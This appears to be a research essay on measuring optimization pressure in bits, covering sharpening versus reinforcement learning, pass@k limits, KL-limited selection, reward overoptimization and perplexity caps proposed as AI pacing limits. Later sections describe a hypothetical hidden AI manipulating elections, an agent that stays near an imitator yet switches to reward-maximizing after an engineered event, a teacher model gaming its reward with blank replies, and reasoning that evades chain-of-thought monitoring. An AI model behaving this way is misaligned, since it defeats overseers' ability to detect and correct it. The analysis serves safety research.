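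On a standard set of 500 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 49.6% with ordinary sampling and 74.8% with power sampling, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. On programming problems, which the training hadn't covered, power sampling scored slightly higher than the trained model (57.3% compared with 53.7%). Its answers were also more varied, so over many attempts it solved more of the maths problems than the trained model did. Much of the gain on maths could be had with a simpler method, since sharpening each token's probabilities separately raised the score to 69.0%.

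Sharpening may not help on harder problems, because it favours whatever the base model already makes likely, including mistakes. If a correct text is half as likely as a wrong one, raising their probabilities to the fourth power makes it a sixteenth as likely. Tomihari and Sato prove that the gain from sharpening depends on the covariance between correctness and log-probability, so sharpening a model that usually assigns high probability to wrong answers can make it less accurate.

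*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used a single training procedure to compare sharpening with rewarding correct answers. For a 4-billion-parameter model on recent competition problems, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling, while training on correct answers gave steady gains. Training a model to maximize its text's probability under the base model was unstable, and one 3-billion-parameter model reached 63.5% on the 500 maths problems before falling to 19.6%. Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so this training favours very short answers. Rewarding correctness took the same model to 66.9% without a collapse.

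These results refute a narrow version of the sharpening view, in which the reward adds nothing to what is already in the base model's probabilities. They don't refute the version that matters most for conditioning, because conditioning on a correct answer also uses a verifier and can make a rare correct text more probable than a common wrong one. Mittal and colleagues measured success on single attempts, so their results don't show whether the base model would have found the same answers with more samples.

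### A few borrowed tokens

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to find where in the text the gain from training appears. They tested Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Power sampling gave no consistent improvement in this test. It scored 13.8% on the 2025 problems, about the same as always taking the most likely next token, and 9.6% on the 2024 problems, where always taking the most likely token scored 16.7%. The limit of 8,192 tokens per answer was part of the reason, since power sampling left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition.

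They then let the base model write the answers but ran the trained model alongside it. They used the trained model's first choice for the next token wherever it differed from the base model's, which happened at about 4% of positions.

| How the answer was written | Problems solved on one attempt | Share of the training gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
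| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

Forcing the first word conditions exactly on how a text begins, and this requires only a prompt. Anyone who knew which word to supply could therefore have gotten about a third of the gain without training, though finding the word took a trained model. The later choices contributed more, and no simple rule replaced them. The trained model writes "Wait" much more often than the base model does, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at set points cut its score to 4.5%.

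The answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four percent is about 250 borrowed tokens per answer. A borrowed token isn't the base model's first choice, so the base model gives it a probability of at most one half. Each one therefore adds at least 1 bit to the combined system's KL divergence from the base model, for a total of at least about 250 bits. By comparison, conditioning on a correct answer to a problem that the base model solves 10% of the time takes only 3.3 bits.

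Much of the difference seems to be wording. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary rewordings, such as paraphrases. A trained model can therefore be hundreds of bits from its base model without having learned to solve anything new.

The combined system also kept more variety than the trained model. Over 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues don't take this as proof that training creates new lines of reasoning. The base model can evidently carry out most of the reasoning if something steers it at the right moments, which its own output probabilities don't do.

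### Impossible, or 40 bits away

Failed attempts only put an upper limit on a model's success rate, though everyone in this dispute uses them as evidence that a model can't do something. *REIN* (2026) makes this point about its own training data and warns against treating even 64 failures as proof that a model lacks the knowledge. The table shows how little a run of failures rules out. The second column gives the success rate at which a run of that length would still happen 5% of the time, and the last column gives the chance that the same number of attempts would reveal a 40-bit success.

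| Failures in a row | Success rate not ruled out | Bits | Chance of finding a 40-bit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 in 86 | 6.4 | 1 in 4.3 billion |
| 1,024 | 1 in 342 | 8.4 | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 8,192 | 1 in 2,735 | 11.4 | 1 in 134 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 334,000 | 18.3 | 1 in 1.1 million |

Researchers can't run enough attempts to distinguish a base model that would solve a problem once in a trillion attempts from one that never would. Strictly speaking, no base model is of the second kind, because these models give every finite text some probability. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large number of attempts, k, even random tokens would include a correct solution. They reply that their base models succeed at realistic values of k, such as 128 or 1,024. This is a fair defence, but it limits their result to solutions within roughly 10 bits of the base model.

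A model's apparent limits also widen as k, the number of attempts, grows. In the experiment on Qwen3-4B, the base model solved 31% of the problems within 16 attempts and 62% within 256, so nearly a third of the problems would have wrongly counted as out of reach with only 16 attempts. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) points out that too few attempts cause the same mistake in training. A problem with a 5% success rate is almost certain to be solved within 256 attempts, but eight attempts all fail about two thirds of the time, so it often looks the same as a problem the model can't solve.

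*MATH-Beyond* (2025) tries to make the comparison cleaner by collecting only problems that the base model failed on every one of a realistic number of attempts. Some of these will be problems the base model can solve but failed by chance. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 36% chance of failing 1,024 times in a row and a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 1,024. A fair test would therefore give both the base model and the trained model a new set of attempts.

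The sampling settings also matter. Yue and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both excluded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held up to 5% of the probability. A solution that requires one of those tokens can't be sampled under these settings, however large k is, even though the model gives it some probability. Both groups also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely. A token 1,000 times less likely than the most likely token becomes 100,000 times less likely, so a solution can be more bits away under the sampler than under the model.

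A trained model could in principle help measure how improbable its successes were under the base model. Let P(x) and Q(x) be the probabilities that the base model and the trained model assign to an output x. The average of P(x)/Q(x) over the trained model's outputs, counting failures as zero, equals the base model's probability of producing the successes that the trained model can produce. This is the biased-coin method applied to text. But if the two models diverge by hundreds of bits, a few very rare outputs would dominate the average, and a sample of ordinary size would usually miss them and underestimate the probability.

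The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Training on answers graded only as right or wrong mostly makes a base model reliable at tasks it already solves once in a few hundred attempts. With partial credit, error messages or examples from a stronger model, training can also make a model reliable at tasks it didn't solve in 256 attempts beforehand. Neither finding shows whether the model's chance of success before training was 2^-7 (7 bits) or 2^-70 (70 bits).

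A limit on sampling the base model doesn't set a limit on training either. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) proves that no amount of training on a fixed set of base-model samples makes up for successes missing from the set. But a developer who keeps sampling from the updated model isn't confined to that set. Eight rounds of 5 bits each could lead to an output that no practical pass@k test would have found in the base model.

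In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies it as correct. People had never written such a proof, so the example shows that a system built on predicting human text can exceed what people have written. It doesn't show that prediction alone is enough, because Claude has had much more training than that, a mathematician worked with it, and a proof checker can test a proof one piece at a time. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) counts 175,187 separate files, which leaves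 a lot of room for partial credit. A base model conditioned on Lean accepting its output as a proof would by definition return a valid proof, if anyone could sample from it. Conditioned only on the heading "Proof of the Riemann hypothesis", it might well return a plausible failure, as in the argument about textbooks from the future. Nobody knows how improbable, in bits, the first condition would be under the purely predictive model from which Claude began, or whether any method could have reached it without further training.

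## Whether the number of bits predicts harm

Even an exact measurement of how improbable an output was under the base model might be of little use in predicting how dangerous it was to ask for that output. Conditions with the same number of bits can require very different amounts of steering, and the number of bits for a single output depends on which model is used to calculate it.

### Improbable without much steering

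A commenter on the limited-bits argument described conditioning a model on a specific run of weather, such as rain on 14 August, sun on the 15th and rain on the 16th. If each day is as likely to be wet as dry, a 60-day run has 60 bits of improbability. But this condition puts little optimization pressure on the model, because every 60-day run is equally improbable and one of them has to happen.

The commenter also suggested a more useful version, in which the weather affects turnout in key districts and voters elect politicians who favour strict regulation of AI. Suppose the run of weather raises the chance of strict regulation from 1 in 32 to 1 in 2. The user has then conditioned on a 60-bit event to make the outcome they care about 4 bits more likely. Whether this is safe depends on how the model explains the weather. If a hidden AI that wanted those politicians elected would be 1,000 times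 more likely than nature to produce this run, the condition multiplies the odds of such an AI by 1,000, which is the effect of about 10 bits in the manipulation formula, not 60. The user also has to search for a run of weather with the right political effects, and that search is optimization by the user rather than the model.

Counts can also be far too low. Ten heads is a 10-bit event if the tosses are fair, but only a 6.5-bit event for the visitor who thought there was a 1% chance that somebody had arranged the coins. A thousand heads would be 1,000 bits for fair tosses and 6.6 bits for the visitor. The visitor's count stops growing because an arranger can lay out any number of heads, so the event is never much less likely than the coins having been arranged.

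If a model assigns a 1% chance to a powerful AI that pursues some outcome and can achieve it, conditioning on that outcome takes at most about 6.6 bits, however hard it would be for anyone else to achieve. A small number of bits can therefore involve a great deal of steering inside the predicted world, so a small number is not necessarily safe.

Luck also adds to the count, so someone who buys one ticket and wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 16 million gets about 24 bits.

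### The choice of reference distribution

Yudkowsky's measure uses only a ranking of outcomes and a default distribution, so it doesn't capture how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks at two ways to include this information.

The first replaces probability with expected value. It measures the share of the default expected value, counted from the worst possible outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Unfortunately, the result depends on the worst outcome listed, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. On the ten-switch lock, all of the default value comes from the lock opening, so opening it counts as 0 bits. Adding a zero-probability outcome a million times worse than a locked door raises this to almost exactly 10 bits.

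The second, from John Wentworth, turns the utility scores into a probability distribution by weighting each outcome by 2 to the power of its utility. Maximizing expected utility is then equivalent to minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome, using a code built for that distribution. But each bit corresponds to one unit of utility, so multiplying all the scores by ten makes the same action worth ten times as many bits. Neither version clearly improves on the ranking.

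The default distribution causes more trouble in practice. In one example, a robot earns 11 bits for tidying a room that otherwise had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy. If the room's owner were surer of the mess and put the chance at one in a million, the robot would earn about 20 bits for the same work. A commenter on the post objected that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and that working out the correct default is basically the whole problem. The commenter also imagined two buttons, one that delivers the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, but pressing the first earns vastly more bits.

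The author answered that the bits compare the world with a counterfactual, and that one could measure them by setting up the messy room twice, once with the robot and once without. This comparison works for rooms. For a predictive model, the default would be the model's own distribution P, which is well defined but differs between models.

In an invented example, a weak model writes a working program for breaking into a bank once in about a billion attempts, which is 30 bits, and a strong model does so once in every eight attempts, which is 3 bits.

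| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance with no selection | 1 in 1.1 billion | 1 in 8 |
| Best of 8, if the scorer prefers working programs | 1 in 134 million | 66% |
| Most that a 5-bit quantilizer allows | 1 in 34 million | 100% |

Limiting selection to 5 bits protects a developer well with the weak model but hardly at all with the strong one. Taylor's bound holds for both, but it is a multiple of the base rate of harm, which is about 134 million times higher for the strong model. A limit on selection therefore keeps harm unlikely only if the base model is very unlikely to cause harm unprompted.

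### Limiting the predictor

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed something close to a limit on the base model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data, so developers should compare their models by perplexity. He wants developers to agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

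A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify a first limit or who would check that developers keep to it.

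OpenAI's figures give the log-perplexity, or average surprise per token, of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a typical 1,000-token stretch of that code is now becoming about 225 bits less improbable each year. This doesn't make any particular goal 225 bits less improbable, because many of those bits may concern wording rather than whether the code works. But it shows roughly how fast a bit count made under last year's model can go out of date.

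Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data but points out that this score doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. His comparison, drawn from OpenAI's own models and reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), is hard to refute. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

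| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concludes that the score tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. OpenAI's data show the same thing over a longer period. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) finds little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

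Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), says that Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. In the terms of the bank example, the proposal would hold down the base rate but not limit the number of bits, so developers would have good reason to use more.

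Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026) estimated how fast capabilities would still improve under a perplexity cap, using 19 open reasoning models released over 18 months. At a fixed base-model perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed for the leading closed models, but if it holds, capping perplexity would at most halve the pace of progress, which is still a large effect. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reaches a similar verdict by argument, calling the limit good but weaker than other proposals.

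This measure also shares some faults with KL divergence. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z can be arbitrarily capable and still have infinite perplexity, because a single impossible letter makes the average infinite. The result also depends on how text is split into tokens. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the surprise per token. A sentence with 300 bits of improbability averages 3 bits per token if it has 100 tokens and 2 if it has 150. Counting bits for the whole text avoids this problem.

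*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with better-predicting base models can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Reading that reasoning is one of the main ways to catch a model misbehaving, so better prediction makes this monitoring less useful. This is a reason to track the base model's perplexity, but the evidence concerns how hard harm is to notice, not how often it happens.

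### Where more selection starts to hurt

Limits on divergence make sense if results get worse as a model moves away from its base. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human preferences and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimized a language model against these imperfect proxies. With more optimization, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

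Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats. Two simple curves fitted the gold score, measured as a gain over the starting model:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β are fitted separately for each method and each proxy. In both formulas, α describes how fast the score improves at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the other at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, so divergence predicted failure quite well for a given proxy and method.

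The relation between bits and harm didn't carry over from one method to another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for a similar gain. To illustrate with invented constants, suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-N, while α is 0.7 and β is 0.28 for reinforcement learning. The gain then peaks at about 1.25 for both methods, after 9 bits for best-of-N and 29 bits for reinforcement learning. At 29 bits, best-of-N would have lost most of its gain. A rule to stop at 15 bits would therefore stop best-of-N after its peak and reinforcement learning before its peak.

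Gao and colleagues gave a reason for this that also applies to other uses of the measure. A model can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without affecting either score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The trained model whose borrowed tokens were mostly rewordings is a later example of the first case. Larger proxies and more training data also moved the peak to a higher KL. Adding a KL penalty during training raised proxy scores at the same divergence but did not measurably improve gold scores, so it worked much like stopping early.

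A simple example shows why selection that helps at first can do damage later. Suppose the true value of outputs follows a bell curve, and a scorer measures it exactly except on one output in 10,000. It gives those outputs enormous scores unrelated to their value, so these outputs rank above all the others.

| Bits of selection | Share of selected outputs that are scoring errors | Average true value, in standard deviations |
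|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.1 |
| 12 | 41% | 2.3 |
| 13 | 82% | 0.8 |
| 14 | 100% | 0 |

The scorer is wrong about only one output in 10,000, but it is still useless at 14 bits. If it were wrong about one in a million, the peak would come at about 16 bits, so we can predict failure from the number of bits only if we know the error rate.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimization. This seems right for errors that people can't recognize, but the table suggests that some warning is possible for errors they can. Finding an error among the base model's outputs would take thousands of checks. At 10 bits, when the average is still at its peak, one selected output in ten is an error,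 so a few dozen checks would almost certainly find one. The warning is short, though, because each further bit doubles the share of errors. It also depends on somebody increasing the selection gradually and looking at the results.

### A bound that grows with the bits

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put the relationship between bits and failure on a firmer footing. They measure a reward model's quality by its mean squared error on the base model's outputs, ε². They also use an average form of coverage, C, which is the ratio of an output's probability under the desired model to its probability under the base model, averaged over the desired model's outputs. They prove that for every method of choosing outputs, there is a case where it falls short of the desired model's true reward by at least

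¼ × √(C × ε²)

This holds however many samples the method draws, because the missing information is about the reward. The theorem applies once C is at least 16. A conditioned model of k bits has C = 2ᵏ, so the unavoidable worst-case loss doubles with every 2 bits. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.01, this loss is 0.08 at 10 bits, 0.16 at 12 and 0.64 at 16. Taylor's bound is an upper limit that grows at the same rate. If harm is squared error, a k-bit quantilizer can raise average harm by a factor of at most 2ᵏ, and therefore the typical error by a factor of at most 2^(k/2).

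This is probably the strongest argument for treating bits as a measure of danger, but it describes a worst case, requires ε as well as k, and concerns lost reward, which may not involve harm.

Best-of-N can match the best possible guarantee, but only under a stricter kind of coverage and with N chosen well. Beyond some value of N it provably gets worse. In one experiment on grade-school maths problems, accuracy rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores stayed high. Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, which uses a form of rejection sampling to penalize the average probability ratio instead of its logarithm. Its performance doesn't degrade as N grows, and in the same experiment the reward model's score stopped rising after a certain point. Somebody still has to set the strength of the penalty. Like lowering the scores of unusual responses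 before best-of-N, the method is meant to discount high scores where the reward model has had little chance to be right.

### A tiny divergence and a huge score

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when reward errors are *heavy-tailed*, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model and almost no gain in true value. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential curve.

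Suppose, for example, that the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t², for t of 1 or more, so that the average error is 2. A modified model matches the base model except that it draws one in every 4,000 outputs from those with an error above 2²⁰, or about a million. Such outputs are 40-bit events under the base model, but because the modified model seeks them out so rarely, the KL divergence is at most 40/4,000, or 0.01 bits. Their average error is about 2 million, which raises the overall average error from 2 to more than 500. If errors are unrelated to true value, true value doesn't change.

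This trick doesn't work with a bell curve. A KL divergence of 0.01 bits can raise the average of a bell curve by at most 0.12 standard deviations, and raising it by 500 standard deviations would take about 180,000 bits. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, optimizing with a KL penalty produces real gains as the penalty weakens. So whether a small KL means a small effect depends on the tails of the reward, which the KL doesn't measure.

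They searched for extreme scores in several open reward models and found results consistent with light tails, so the theorem doesn't describe what went wrong in experiments like Gao's. They warn that heavy tails are common in the real world and that future rewards may have them. Money earned and video views are likely candidates. A reward that can only be 0 or 1 can't have this problem, because no single output can score high enough to dominate the average. But the same arithmetic applies to harm whatever the reward is, which is why a 1-bit change could make the one-in-a-million disaster 7% likely.

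The average probability ratio can be high even when the KL divergence is low. In the example with 2²⁰, the KL divergence is 0.01 bits, but the average ratio is about 69,000, as high as for a model conditioned on a 16-bit event. The ratio would therefore be a better warning sign for developers, but it is much harder to estimate from samples because it depends mostly on outputs that hardly ever appear.

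### Close to the imitator, far from the human

All of these results assume that the base model is worth staying close to, but people usually trust the human behaviour it learned from. Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024) show that a model can stay close to an imitator of a trusted person and still behave in ways that person never would.

The imitator is an ideal Bayesian model that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on simpler ones. One explanation is that the person always behaves as they have so far, and another is that they behave this way until some unprecedented event and from then on do whatever maximizes a certain reward. Both fit the recordings perfectly, so no amount of data from before the event can distinguish them. The second gets less weight only because it takes longer to describe.

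Suppose the extra description takes 30 bits. An agent that waits for the event, or causes it, and then maximizes reward for a million actions is about 30 bits from the imitator over the whole period. After the first few odd actions, the imitator assigns high probability to more of them, so the rest add almost nothing to the total. If the real person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking each of those actions, the same behaviour would be about 10 million bits from the person. Even a strict-looking KL limit of a hundredth of a bit per action allows 10,000 bits over the million actions, far more than the 30 or so needed for the switch.

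Neural networks aren't ideal Bayesians, and Cohen and colleagues say that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure. They found a milder version when they trained a language model to play a teacher and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. Under a KL limit, the model learned to leave many of its own replies blank. Few teachers would follow this simple strategy, but the base model gave it a high enough probability that the limit didn't prevent it.

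The result weakens the hope that an amortized system will stay near the behaviour it learned. That hope is most reasonable in familiar situations, where data have ruled out the strange explanations, but an agent that gains from unfamiliar situations has a reason to bring them about. Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing the principle in their title with "don't do anything I *mightn't* do". Their alternative imitator gives an action a high probability only if all the leading explanations of the person's behaviour do, and it asks for help when those explanations conflict. A single explanation that predicts a sudden switch in behaviour therefore can't make the switch probable. The design is still theoretical because nobody knows how to run it at the scale of a language model. An agent that asked for help in every new situation might also get little done.
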